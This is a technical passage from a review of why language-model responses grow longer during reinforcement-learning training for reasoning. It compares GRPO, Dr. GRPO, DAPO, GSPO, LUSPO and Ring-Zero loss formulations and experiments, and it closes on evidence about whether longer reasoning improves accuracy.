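Fatemi and colleagues tested their prediction on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They picked four olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench that the model had failed to solve despite many attempts. They then trained it with PPO on only those four problems, with a limit of 20,000 tokens. Every response earned a reward of −0.5.

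The loss fell as the model's responses got longer. Fatemi and colleagues see this correlation as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth. The evidence is weaker than that because, with a constant negative reward, their own formula gives a lower loss whenever responses lengthen, whatever the cause.

Responses grew longer even though none was ever correct, so training can't have favoured longer reasoning for producing correct answers. At least in this setting, the growth had some cause other than the model learning a useful skill.

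The result does not carry over directly to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. When all the responses in a group are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so none is penalized for being wrong. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on the same four problems, the responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model still applied, and they think short responses incurred less of it. So under GRPO, wrong answers can increase length only on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

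The team also trained the same model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 16%, 25% and 37.5% of the time on average. Accuracy rose and responses got shorter in all three sets under both PPO and GRPO. This fits the prediction that responses shorten once correct answers become common.

### The stop-token account

Fatemi and colleagues also dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation for GRPO. They object that although the response length appears in the denominator, the numerator is a sum over the same tokens and grows with it. At the start of an update, every probability ratio is 1, so the average over tokens equals the advantage at any length. In the running example, both wrong responses contribute −1 to the objective.

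That is true of each response's total, but Liu and colleagues were describing the push on each token, which does get weaker as the response gets longer. Fatemi and colleagues rely on the same effect in another theorem in their paper. They compare a short and a long correct response and conclude that the first token of the short one generally gets the stronger push, because each push is divided by the length of its response. The objection therefore barely weakens the original argument.

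Their own account of GRPO centres on the end marker that closes every finished response. The update makes stopping at that point less likely if the response is wrong and more likely if it is correct. A model that is mostly wrong would learn to keep writing. This mechanism does not need either of the divisions that Dr. GRPO removes, so it could also operate under Dr. GRPO.

The account is incomplete because the update also lowers the probability of every other token in a wrong response, which makes stopping more likely wherever the model could have stopped but continued. *Cliff* (2026) adds up these pushes towards stopping or continuing across a group and concludes that GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones are longer, on average, than the wrong ones. If every token in the running example counts equally, the correct responses contribute 1,000 pushes towards continuing and the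 wrong ones 2,000 towards stopping, so the net effect is to shorten responses. This sum seems to assume that the model could realistically stop at any token, but it is very unlikely to stop in the middle of an equation.

Experiments give the stop-token account some support. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A response earned 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct solution. Responses grew faster, and their length stayed higher, when the researchers divided the advantages by the standard deviation than when they skipped that step.

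Park and colleagues then repeated the run with the division twice, once keeping only the positive advantages and once only the negative ones. Length changed much as it had in the full run when they kept only the negative advantages, and much as it had in the run without the division when they kept only the positive ones. They conclude that negative updates alone caused the early growth.

They attribute the extra length to the effect of GRPO's second division on the end marker. Early in training, the model's rewards were only 0 or 0.1, so their standard deviation was tiny and dividing by it made the advantages about 20 times larger. The large negative updates lowered the probability of the end marker, and the model kept writing after it had given its answer. The researchers saw the same effect on length in a Llama model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 60% with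 the division and 85% without it, though a model twice the size did slightly better with the division (86%) than without it (84%).

The extra text came after the answer, so it was not reasoning. The experiment shows that negative updates can make a model slow to stop, but R1-Zero's growth was in the chain of thought before the answer. Negative updates could presumably also delay the tag that closes the chain of thought, since it too is a token in the response, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

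Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, provide related evidence, also from Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown. They attribute the growth to GRPO's practice of spreading one advantage evenly over all tokens and scaling it by length. They compared GRPO with a simpler procedure that raises the probability of correct responses and, in one version, also lowers the probability of wrong ones. Wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under the version that trained on both kinds of response. When the procedure trained only on correct responses, wrong answers stayed about as long as correct ones, but accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 65.9% for training on both.

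Like the experiment by Park and colleagues, this one traces the growth in length to training on wrong responses. It can't separate the effect of the weaker penalty per token from that of the lower probability of stopping, because both come from negative advantages.

### Growth under the corrected loss

In the original experiment, responses still lengthened while the reward was rising under Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the loss function causes the growth. Length normalization can explain why GRPO's responses kept growing afterwards, but the earlier growth needs another cause. Learning a useful skill would explain it, and the stop-token mechanism might too, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

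Length normalization should also make correct responses shorter, but they grew slightly under GRPO in the experiment by Samineni and colleagues, and far more in R1-Zero. *Ring-Zero* uses a token-level loss to encourage longer responses, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that length normalization lengthens them.

Liu and colleagues argue that a rising length curve is poor evidence of better reasoning because the bias also lengthens responses, though they do not claim that it explains all of the growth. Their comparisons support this argument for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They did not retrain R1-Zero's 685-billion-parameter base model, so it is unknown how much of R1-Zero's growth came from the loss.

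## The view that habits learned on hard problems spread to easy ones

Responses get longer during training even on questions that the model already answers correctly every time, where extra reasoning can't improve accuracy and there are no wrong answers to penalize. Wu and colleagues call this growth "length shift" and explain it as a habit that the model acquires on hard problems and carries over to easy ones.

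### How a habit could spread

Training strengthens checking and exploring because they help the model solve hard problems, and a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize unneeded text. The same weights produce every response, so an update that makes "wait" more likely in the middle of an olympiad problem probably also makes it a little more likely in the middle of a simple sum.

GRPO does nothing to reverse the growth in response length on easy problems. If every rollout for an arithmetic question is correct, the advantages are all zero, whether the responses take 200 tokens or 3,000.

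### Growth on questions the model always solves

To look for this effect, Wu and colleagues collected questions for which every rollout was correct at the start of training. They trained the same base model with GRPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions and receives no reward. Under both methods, the average response to these questions got longer, on both training questions and separate test questions.

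The result on the test questions is more informative because those questions produce no updates, so the growth in response length there must come from training on other questions. Some of the training questions may have produced an occasional wrong answer and a nonzero update, since a model that solves a question 99% of the time still has a 72% chance of getting all 32 attempts right.

Supervised fine-tuning uses no rollouts or advantages, so GRPO's loss can't be the only cause of the shift in length. But the worked solutions used for fine-tuning may have been long even for easy questions, in which case the model was simply imitating them.

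Wu and colleagues also counted how often about 50 "reasoning words" and phrases, such as "wait", "however" and "hmm", appeared in responses to test problems. The counts rose during GRPO training both on problems the model always solved and on problems it solved less than 60% of the time. Responses also grew longer, especially on the hard problems. The researchers think each of these words tends to start a new stretch of reasoning.

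The word counts are weaker evidence than the lengths. The list includes "then", "therefore" and "some", which would appear more often in any longer piece of mathematics, so the counts can't show that the words caused the growth.

### Dynamic outlier truncation

Wu and colleagues' remedy, dynamic outlier truncation, acts only on groups in which every response is correct. It computes the mean length $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's lengths, and cuts off any response that exceeds

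$$T=\mu+3\sigma$$

by at least 32 tokens. The software then scores the shortened response again. If the cut removed the final answer, the reward drops from 1 to 0.

For example, suppose 31 correct responses take 1,000 tokens each and one takes 6,000. The cutoff is roughly 3,800 tokens. If truncating the long response removes its answer, its advantage becomes about −5.6, while each of the others gets about +0.18. The group previously provided no training signal, but now it trains the model away from the long response. The method changes only groups in which every response is correct, so it does not affect long attempts at hard problems.

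The researchers applied the method to three models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They limited training responses to 8,000 tokens and allowed about 32,000 in the tests. The results on AIME 2024 were as follows:

| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0% | 52.2% | 15,498 | 5,151 |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 62.6% | 13,088 | 4,903 |
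| 32 billion | 72.4% | 73.2% | 10,299 | 4,151 |

Truncation accounts for only a small part of these reductions in length. When the researchers trained the smallest model without truncation but kept the rest of the procedure, responses still fell to 6,879 tokens, with an accuracy of 51.5%. The 8,000-token limit probably explains much of that fall.

The remaining difference is still good evidence that length habits spread between questions. Truncation changed fewer than 0.5% of training responses, all in groups where every answer was correct, yet it made responses to the much harder AIME problems 25% shorter. Here the habit spread from easy problems to hard ones. When the researchers applied the cutoff to every group instead, accuracy on AIME fell to 47.8%, which suggests that some of the longest responses to hard problems were useful.

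### Length inertia in Ring-Zero

*Ring-Zero* calls the same kind of growth "length inertia." It tracked simple questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt, and found that the responses kept getting longer during training. It seems to have drawn these questions from each training batch, whereas Wu and colleagues followed a fixed set. As a model improves, it answers harder questions on the first attempt, so harder questions could account for some of the growth.

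The researchers also trained their 104-billion-parameter model with response limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Under the higher limit, the average response was nearly twice as long, but the reward was only marginally higher. They conclude that the model used the extra tokens on all problems, not just difficult ones. The averages don't establish this, because if many responses to very hard problems run until they reach the limit, doubling it raises the average even when responses to easy problems stay the same length.

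Another experiment compared two rules for the format reward. Under the looser rule, which only required tags around the reasoning, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model kept producing garbled text after its answer. The stricter rule prevented this growth by also requiring tags around the answer and an end marker straight after them. The experiment confirms that useless text can accumulate when the reward doesn't discourage it. It provides little evidence about whether habits spread from hard problems to easy ones, since garbled text after an answer doesn't help on any problem.

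The researchers attribute length inertia to their token-level loss, which gives longer responses more total weight. But when every rollout for a question is correct, the advantage is zero and the extra weight has no effect. The loss could lengthen responses to such a question only by first changing the model's behaviour on other questions, so their explanation also relies on habits spreading.

### Unneeded text in successful responses

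In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe how training could reinforce unneeded text on a question without any habit spreading from other questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and scanned its reasoning sentence by sentence for the first point where a program could extract the correct answer. As accuracy improved, words related to checking became more frequent both before and after that point.

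In one of their examples, the model has to find how many minutes a walk takes. Early in training, it worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but failed to convert the time to minutes. Later it gave the correct answer, 204. Later still, it gave 204, checked its work again and repeated the answer.

Wei and colleagues also compared correct and wrong responses to the same questions. Even early in training, the correct ones repeated their final answer slightly more often. GRPO then reinforces the repetition as strongly as the reasoning that found the answer. If this makes repetition more common among correct responses, the next update reinforces it again.

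GRPO reinforces whatever tends to accompany success, so this loop can work even if the repetition doesn't help. But the initial difference in repetition between correct and wrong responses was slight, and it may arise partly because the model reaches its answer later in wrong responses, which leaves less room to repeat it.

The team's remedy, dynamic rollout editing, adds an edited copy of each suitable response to the group. The procedure finds an early point where the model can stop and still answer correctly, removes the reasoning after that point and has the model rewrite its final response. An edited correct response scores 1, an unedited correct response 0 and a wrong response −1. The update excludes the opening shared by the original and its edited copy, so that the original's lower score doesn't discourage useful reasoning. When the researchers removed this exclusion, the reasoning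 before the answer shrank the most and accuracy later declined.

They tested the method on three Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the models used 72% to 78% as many reasoning tokens as before. Average accuracy rose by less than half a point for two models and fell by one point for the largest. On selected AIME problems, most of the reduction came after the correct answer first appeared, so much of that later text was evidently unnecessary.

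After plain GRPO, the same models used 91% to 98% of their original tokens. This comparison somewhat favors the editing method, because the researchers chose its stopping point by response length but generally ran the other methods for 100 steps. The small reductions under plain GRPO show that the feedback loop doesn't always make responses longer.

### The mix of easy and hard problems

If models learn their habits on hard problems, the choice of training problems should affect response length. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, argue that developers encourage long responses when they remove easy problems to save computation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 without a length penalty on a set that included many moderately easy problems, which the model usually but not always solved.

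After this training, the average response length on AIME 2025 fell from 21,090 to 10,604 tokens, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.0%. A second stage on harder problems raised accuracy to 70.0%.

The experiment has no matching run without the easy problems, so it can't isolate their effect. The researchers also limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, and more than 15% of responses reached that limit at the start, so the limit alone could have shortened responses considerably. Two other results fit the habit view poorly. Responses on AIME shortened further, to 9,368 tokens, during the second stage, which used harder problems. And on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school word problems, the final model's responses were about 6% longer than the original model's.

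*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence by training models on one problem at a time and examining patterns in their internal activity. Training on a hard problem lengthened responses and strengthened two patterns associated with wordy connecting phrases, while training on an easy or medium problem weakened both patterns. This supports the claim that the habit comes from hard problems, but it casts doubt on the claim that the habit is useful there, because the patterns were associated more with filler than with calculation.

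*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that methods favouring partly solved questions produced longer responses than uniform sampling. But the researchers measured length on the questions each method selected, and harder questions call for longer responses anyway.

### Separating the three explanations

Longer responses to mastered questions are evidence against learned ability as the full explanation, but the loss function could still be a cause. If length normalization makes wrong answers longer on hard problems, that tendency could also spread to easy ones through the shared weights. The habit view is easier to tell apart from this explanation when the loss has no length bias. If the habit view is right, responses to mastered questions should still lengthen under such a loss, as long as longer reasoning increases reward on hard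 problems.

A direct test would be to train a model with such a loss and track response length on a fixed set of test questions that it could already solve. Wu and colleagues tracked suitable questions but trained with length normalization. The closest available evidence is the growth in response length on easy questions in *Ring-Zero*'s first stage, where the loss adds up the tokens without dividing by response length, as the exact gradient does. But that run still divided rewards by their standard deviation, and the set of easy questions may have changed.

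*Ring-Zero* also reports a result that the habit view has trouble explaining. It compared two losses on the 104-billion-parameter model, and responses grew longer under the token-level loss but stayed about the same length under the sample-level loss. Hard problems, a correctness reward and shared weights were evidently not enough to lengthen responses. A defender of the view could reply that the sample-level loss never taught the model to reason at length on hard problems, so there was no habit to spread.

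The habit view also predicts that correct responses should lengthen, yet Samineni and colleagues found that the growth in length under GRPO came mainly from wrong ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B even when the reward favoured short responses. Length fell at first and then rose, mostly because wrong responses got longer.

Models adjust their length to difficulty, even among easy questions. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), a model trained to imitate R1 averaged 2,323 tokens on mathematics questions that both it and a comparison model found easy, and 3,126 on questions that were easy for only one of them. A habit of adding the same amount of text to every answer would not produce this difference, but it could still raise the minimum length, and more than 2,000 tokens is a lot for an easy question.

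Training on hard problems can also shorten responses. This happened when Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on AIME problems that it solved only some of the time. That model already wrote long responses before this training, as did the Qwen3 models whose responses became slightly shorter under plain GRPO. The habit view may therefore apply mainly while a model is first learning to reason at length.

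## Whether removing length normalization shortens responses

Removing length normalization shortened wrong answers in the experiments with Dr. GRPO, as expected if normalization makes them longer. Other teams have since removed it and seen responses grow faster. Both results can be correct, because normalization also favours short correct answers, so removing it can make correct answers longer. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

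### Four projects, two outcomes

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, describe a training system built around the base model Qwen2.5-32B. They found that GRPO's sample-level loss led to an unhealthy increase in response length and in entropy, a measure of how random the model's choice of tokens is. Their algorithm, also called DAPO, uses a token-level loss. It adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a group and divides by the group's total number of tokens:

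$$J_{\text{DAPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C_1+C_2+\dots+C_G}{|o_1|+|o_2|+\dots+|o_G|}\right]$$

Here $C_i$ is the sum of the clipped token terms of response $i$. These terms are the same as in GRPO's objective, except that there is no drift penalty and the lower and upper clipping limits, $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, can differ.

Yu and colleagues give two reasons for replacing GRPO's loss with a token-level loss. Under GRPO, each token in a long response counts for little, so the model learns slowly from the reasoning in good long responses. GRPO also barely penalizes the gibberish and repetition that they often found in excessively long responses. The first problem should hold length down and the second should push it up, so by this argument, correcting both could make responses longer or shorter.

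In their experiments, the token-level loss made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 41% to 42% when they added it. (Plain GRPO had reached 30%, and the full recipe reached 50%.)

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, from the Chinese company Meituan, reports the opposite effect on length. Its researchers started from Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that also divides by length. They removed the division and named the result LUSPO. Responses to validation problems became 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as under GSPO, and accuracy rose too:

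| Model | Loss | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

*Ring-Zero* changed its loss between training stages to control response length. The base model tended to write short responses, so in the first stage the researchers summed the loss over tokens without dividing by length. They expected this loss to make responses grow without bound once the model wrote long chains of thought, so they restored the division for the second stage. The model's score on AIME 2026 still rose in that stage, from 88.1% to 92.5%.

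In the second stage, the researchers also dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so that stage doesn't isolate the effect of changing the loss. Their comparison of the two losses on the 104-billion-parameter model is better evidence. In that comparison, responses grew only without length normalization.

### How much each response counts

In the running example, two correct responses take 200 and 800 tokens, and two wrong ones take 400 and 1,600. With division by length, each correct response has a total weight of +1 in the update, and each wrong one has −1. Without that division or the division by the standard deviation, the weights are +100, +400, −200 and −800, up to a common constant factor. The wrong responses then have twice the combined weight of the correct ones.

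Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, work out the general case. If $k$ of a group's $G$ responses are correct, the token-level objective is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar{T}_+\,\bar{\delta}_+-\bar{T}_-\,\bar{\delta}_-\right)$$

$N$ is the total number of tokens in the group. $\bar{T}_+$ and $\bar{T}_-$ are the average lengths of the correct and wrong responses, which are 500 and 1,000 in the example. $\bar{\delta}_+$ and $\bar{\delta}_-$ are the average contributions of their tokens, excluding the advantage. The longer side therefore gets more weight, which Huang and colleagues call sign-length coupling. In a sample-level loss, the two average lengths drop out and the sides balance.

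The number of correct responses changes the size of the update but not the balance between positive and negative advantages. If seven of eight responses are correct, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65, so the positive advantages add up to 2.65 and offset the negative one. The LUSPO paper predicts that high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them, but that would require something besides the advantages to upset the balance.

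Removing length normalization undoes both of its effects, so wrong answers should get shorter and correct answers longer. Average length then falls or rises depending on which group changes more. This would explain why the four projects' results differ if long, low-quality wrong answers dominated in the experiments with DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and correct answers dominated in the other two.

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called Balanced Aggregation. It averages over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses on each side. The losses divide the total pull in the running example as follows:

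| Loss | Correct, 200 tokens | Correct, 800 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens | Wrong, 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| DAPO or Dr. GRPO | 7% | 27% | 13% | 53% |
| Balanced Aggregation | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both weight all tokens within a group equally, but they weight groups differently. DAPO divides each group's summed loss by that group's token count, so a group of long responses has no more influence than a group of short ones. Dr. GRPO divides every group's summed loss by the same constant, so a group of long responses has more influence. DAPO also keeps the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which Dr. GRPO removes.

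Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, changing only which of three rules the loss used to combine tokens. The 7B model's wrong responses were consistently longer than its correct ones. As the formula predicts, that model's loss drifted far above zero under the token-level rule and stayed close to zero under the other two.

Averaged over six benchmarks, the token-level loss reached a higher peak accuracy than the sample-level loss in three of the four pairings of model and data, but the sample-level loss had higher accuracy at the end of training in three of the four. The gaps at the end of training ranged from 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that a token-level loss does better when response lengths vary widely and the gap between correct and wrong answers is small.

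The starting model matters too. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the developers of Dr. GRPO, tested common training techniques one at a time on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A token-level loss helped base models but did little for versions that had already been through post-training. The researchers suspect that conflicting advice about such techniques comes from differences in training data, settings and starting models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the choice of normalization likewise depends on the setup.

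### Clipping and the shrinking responses of GSPO

LUSPO's researchers think that clipping upsets the balance between correct and wrong responses in GSPO. Zheng and colleagues introduced GSPO in 2025 partly to stabilize the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. GRPO compares the new and old probability of every token separately. GSPO makes one comparison for the whole response, using the geometric mean of the token ratios:

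$$s_i=\Bigg(\prod_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\Bigg)^{1/|o_i|}$$

$$J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

The objective never divides by length explicitly, but the exponent $1/|o_i|$ has the same effect. Differentiating $s_i$ brings the exponent down in front of the sum:

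$$\nabla_\theta s_i=s_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

LUSPO multiplies each response's term by $|o_i|$, which cancels the fraction.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* attributes the imbalance to the responses that clipping removes. A correct response stops contributing once $s_i$ rises above the upper limit, and a wrong response stops contributing once $s_i$ falls below the lower limit. GSPO discards far more text because it clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

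The upper limit is also wider than the lower one. Yu and colleagues had widened it, a change they call Clip-Higher, to let unlikely tokens gain more probability. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it. LUSPO's experiments used much narrower limits, suited to whole responses, but kept the upper one wider. A correct response stops contributing to the update when its tokens have become 0.25% more likely on average, and a wrong one when its tokens have become 0.2% less likely on average.

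Wrong responses therefore tend to drop out sooner, so the update comes mostly from correct ones. Dividing by length gives short correct responses the most weight per token, so the model's responses keep getting shorter.

Suppose clipping removes the 1,600-token wrong response from the running example. The push per token is then +0.005 for the 200-token correct response, +0.00125 for the 800-token correct response and −0.0025 for the 400-token wrong one, so the shortest response is reinforced most strongly. Without dividing by length, every remaining token gets a push of the same size, and the shortest response loses this advantage.

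A comparison on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct gives this account some support. When only the loss changed, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. Both losses divide by length, so the division can't explain the difference by itself. In the first update on each batch of responses, all the ratios equal 1, so the two losses give the same update. The difference must therefore arise in later updates, the ones that clipping affects.

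However, the paper supports its account with length curves rather than counts of the correct and wrong responses that clipping removed. In later updates, GSPO also weights unclipped tokens differently from GRPO, which could contribute to the difference.

LUSPO also improved accuracy when GSPO's responses didn't collapse. On the mix of training data that made the vision model's responses grow even under GSPO, LUSPO's responses were still longer, and it averaged 45.9% on the benchmarks, compared with 43.6% for GSPO.

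Clipping of this kind can't explain the growth in *Ring-Zero*, whose algorithm caps the probability ratio but keeps every token in the update, including those from wrong responses. *Ring-Zero* attributes the growth to summing over tokens, which gives long correct responses a stronger signal. The same sum strengthens the penalty on long wrong responses, so this explanation works only if long responses are correct often enough. That is plausible for a very large model on hard problems, where a short attempt may have little chance of success.

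### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how correct and wrong responses separately affect length, using two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They calculated GRPO's advantages as usual, then dropped either the correct or the wrong responses before the update. Because the formula divides by response length, they expected training on correct responses alone to favour short answers and training on wrong responses alone to favour long ones.

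They measured accuracy instead of length, but one of their tests gives indirect evidence. They lowered the limit on test responses from 32,768 tokens to 8,192, which should hurt a model more if it relies on long responses. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost the following numbers of percentage points:

| Responses used in training | Loss | Points lost on AIME 2024 | Points lost on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
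| Wrong only | GRPO | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Correct only | GRPO | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Wrong only | Dr. GRPO | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Correct only | Dr. GRPO | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Under GRPO, the lower limit hurt performance more after training on wrong responses, as expected. But most of the gap remained under Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards. Training on wrong responses therefore seems to lengthen responses for some reason other than length normalization. One possible reason is that negative updates lower the probability of the end marker, as Park and colleagues observed in their experiments.

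The evidence is weak because the accuracy a model loses under a length limit only roughly indicates how long its responses are. Before any of this training, the model lost 9.6 points on AIME and 10.4 on AMC under such a limit, so even training on wrong responses alone reduced its reliance on long answers. The training limit of 8,192 tokens may explain this reduction, because responses that ran past it without reaching an answer counted as wrong, and training on wrong responses then discouraged them.

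### Length under different losses

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* offers more direct evidence, because it tracked the lengths of correct and wrong responses under several losses. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only GRPO and DRPO made wrong responses much longer than correct ones. DRPO doesn't use GRPO's advantages and was meant to favour short correct answers, but it also divides by length, because it scores each response by the average log-probability of its tokens. Since the two methods are otherwise so different, their shared pattern is good evidence that dividing by length makes wrong answers longer relative to correct ones.

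Training with these two losses was unstable on that base model but stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long responses. The researchers trace the difference to how much length varied among responses to the same question. The standard deviation was 110% of the average length for the base model and 45% for the distilled model. When one response is ten times as long as another, dividing by length gives each of its tokens a tenth of the weight. The weights differ much less when responses are about equally long, which may be why the choice of loss seems to matter more for base models.

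The same team also tried to shorten responses by sampling 16 per question and training on only the eight shortest. But both models wrote longer responses than they did with DAPO's loss and no length control. The researchers suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers from which the model would have learned what to avoid. The filter also removed long correct answers, and that should have shortened responses, so losing the penalty on long wrong answers apparently had a larger effect. This supports Yu and colleagues' argument that training needs to penalize long wrong answers strongly.

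### Why an unbiased loss can still change length

*Ring-Zero* restores the division by response length that Dr. GRPO and LUSPO remove. Both changes are meant to eliminate a length bias, but they rely on different meanings of bias. For Dr. GRPO, an update is unbiased if, on average, it follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, which requires a plain sum over tokens. For *Ring-Zero*, eliminating bias means that the size of a response's contribution doesn't depend on its length, which requires dividing by the number of tokens.

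Response length can change even when updates follow the exact gradient. If longer answers are more often correct, the exact gradient makes responses longer. If extra text doesn't affect correctness, the gradient neither encourages nor discourages it, but length can still drift through chance variation in the sampled responses. Removing the division by length can worsen the effect of this variation, since a few very long responses then supply much of the update.

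The derivation also assumes that the current model generated the responses. By the later updates on each batch, the model has changed, so this is no longer quite true, and clipping has begun to remove some of the signal.

In preliminary experiments, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tested two update schedules on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The first, DAPO's default, made 16 updates from each batch of responses to 512 questions. Responses began to shrink, and test scores fell. The second made one update from each batch of responses to 64 questions. Responses kept growing, and scores remained stable.

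The length trend therefore reversed even though the loss formula stayed the same. The researchers suspect a growing mismatch between the generation and training programs, which calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. LUSPO's settings imply eight updates per batch, so its comparison with GSPO might also have produced a different result under another update schedule.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

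The clearest test would vary length normalization and the number of updates per batch separately. Researchers would train the same base model on the same questions with and without length normalization, making one update per batch in some runs and eight or more in others. They would keep the reward, the response limit and the division by the standard deviation the same, leave out any length penalty, and adjust the learning rates so that the updates were about equally large.

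During each run, they would record the lengths of correct and wrong responses on a fixed set of test questions, and count how many correct and wrong responses clipping affected. They would need to repeat the runs several times, because length can drift by chance. Repeating the experiment on a model that already reasons at length would test whether the result depends on the starting model.

Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch. If clipping explains LUSPO's longer responses, removing length normalization should lengthen responses much less in runs with one update per batch than in runs with many. If responses grow just as much with one update, and correct answers account for the growth, *Ring-Zero*'s explanation becomes more likely. If responses get shorter, mainly because wrong answers get shorter, Dr. GRPO and DAPO would show the usual effect of removing length normalization,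 and LUSPO's result would be an exception that depends on clipping.

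## Whether longer reasoning makes answers more accurate

Longer reasoning is worth the extra computation only if it makes answers more accurate. Researchers have tested this by comparing right and wrong answers across a whole benchmark, comparing long and short responses to the same question, and making models write more or less than they otherwise would. These methods measure different things. Models may write longer responses to harder problems even if length doesn't affect accuracy, and longer responses to the same problem may be wrong more often even if shortening them would not have corrected them.

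### Right and wrong answers across a benchmark

Fatemi and colleagues argue that brevity and accuracy go together. They report the average length, in tokens, of correct and wrong responses from two reasoning models and two ordinary ones:

| Model | MATH-500, correct | MATH-500, wrong | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
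| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

Differences in problem difficulty alone could produce this large gap. For example, a model could solve an easy problem 90% of the time, always using 2,000 tokens, and a hard problem 10% of the time, always using 10,000. Over 100 attempts at each, its correct responses would average 2,800 tokens and its wrong ones 9,200. The wrong responses would be more than three times as long, as they are for the first model on MATH-500, even though length had no effect on whether any attempt succeeded.

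Endless repetition adds to the gap too, since a model stuck in a loop writes a very long response and usually never answers.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 reached 93.3% accuracy in its third and fourth shortest groups but 44.4% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still reached 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its best. The paper attributes this to Qwen3 writing so much on every problem that a long response does not indicate trouble with the problem. But a model that solves most of the hard problems would also have similar accuracy across the groups, even if difficulty alone determined length.

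### Long and short responses to the same question

Comparing several responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares the shortest, the longest and a randomly chosen response to each question. Choosing the shortest raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over a random choice. Choosing the longest lowered average accuracy across all the benchmarks by 5.4 to 18.8 points. The comparison excludes responses that hit the length limit while still reasoning, so endless loops don't explain the difference.

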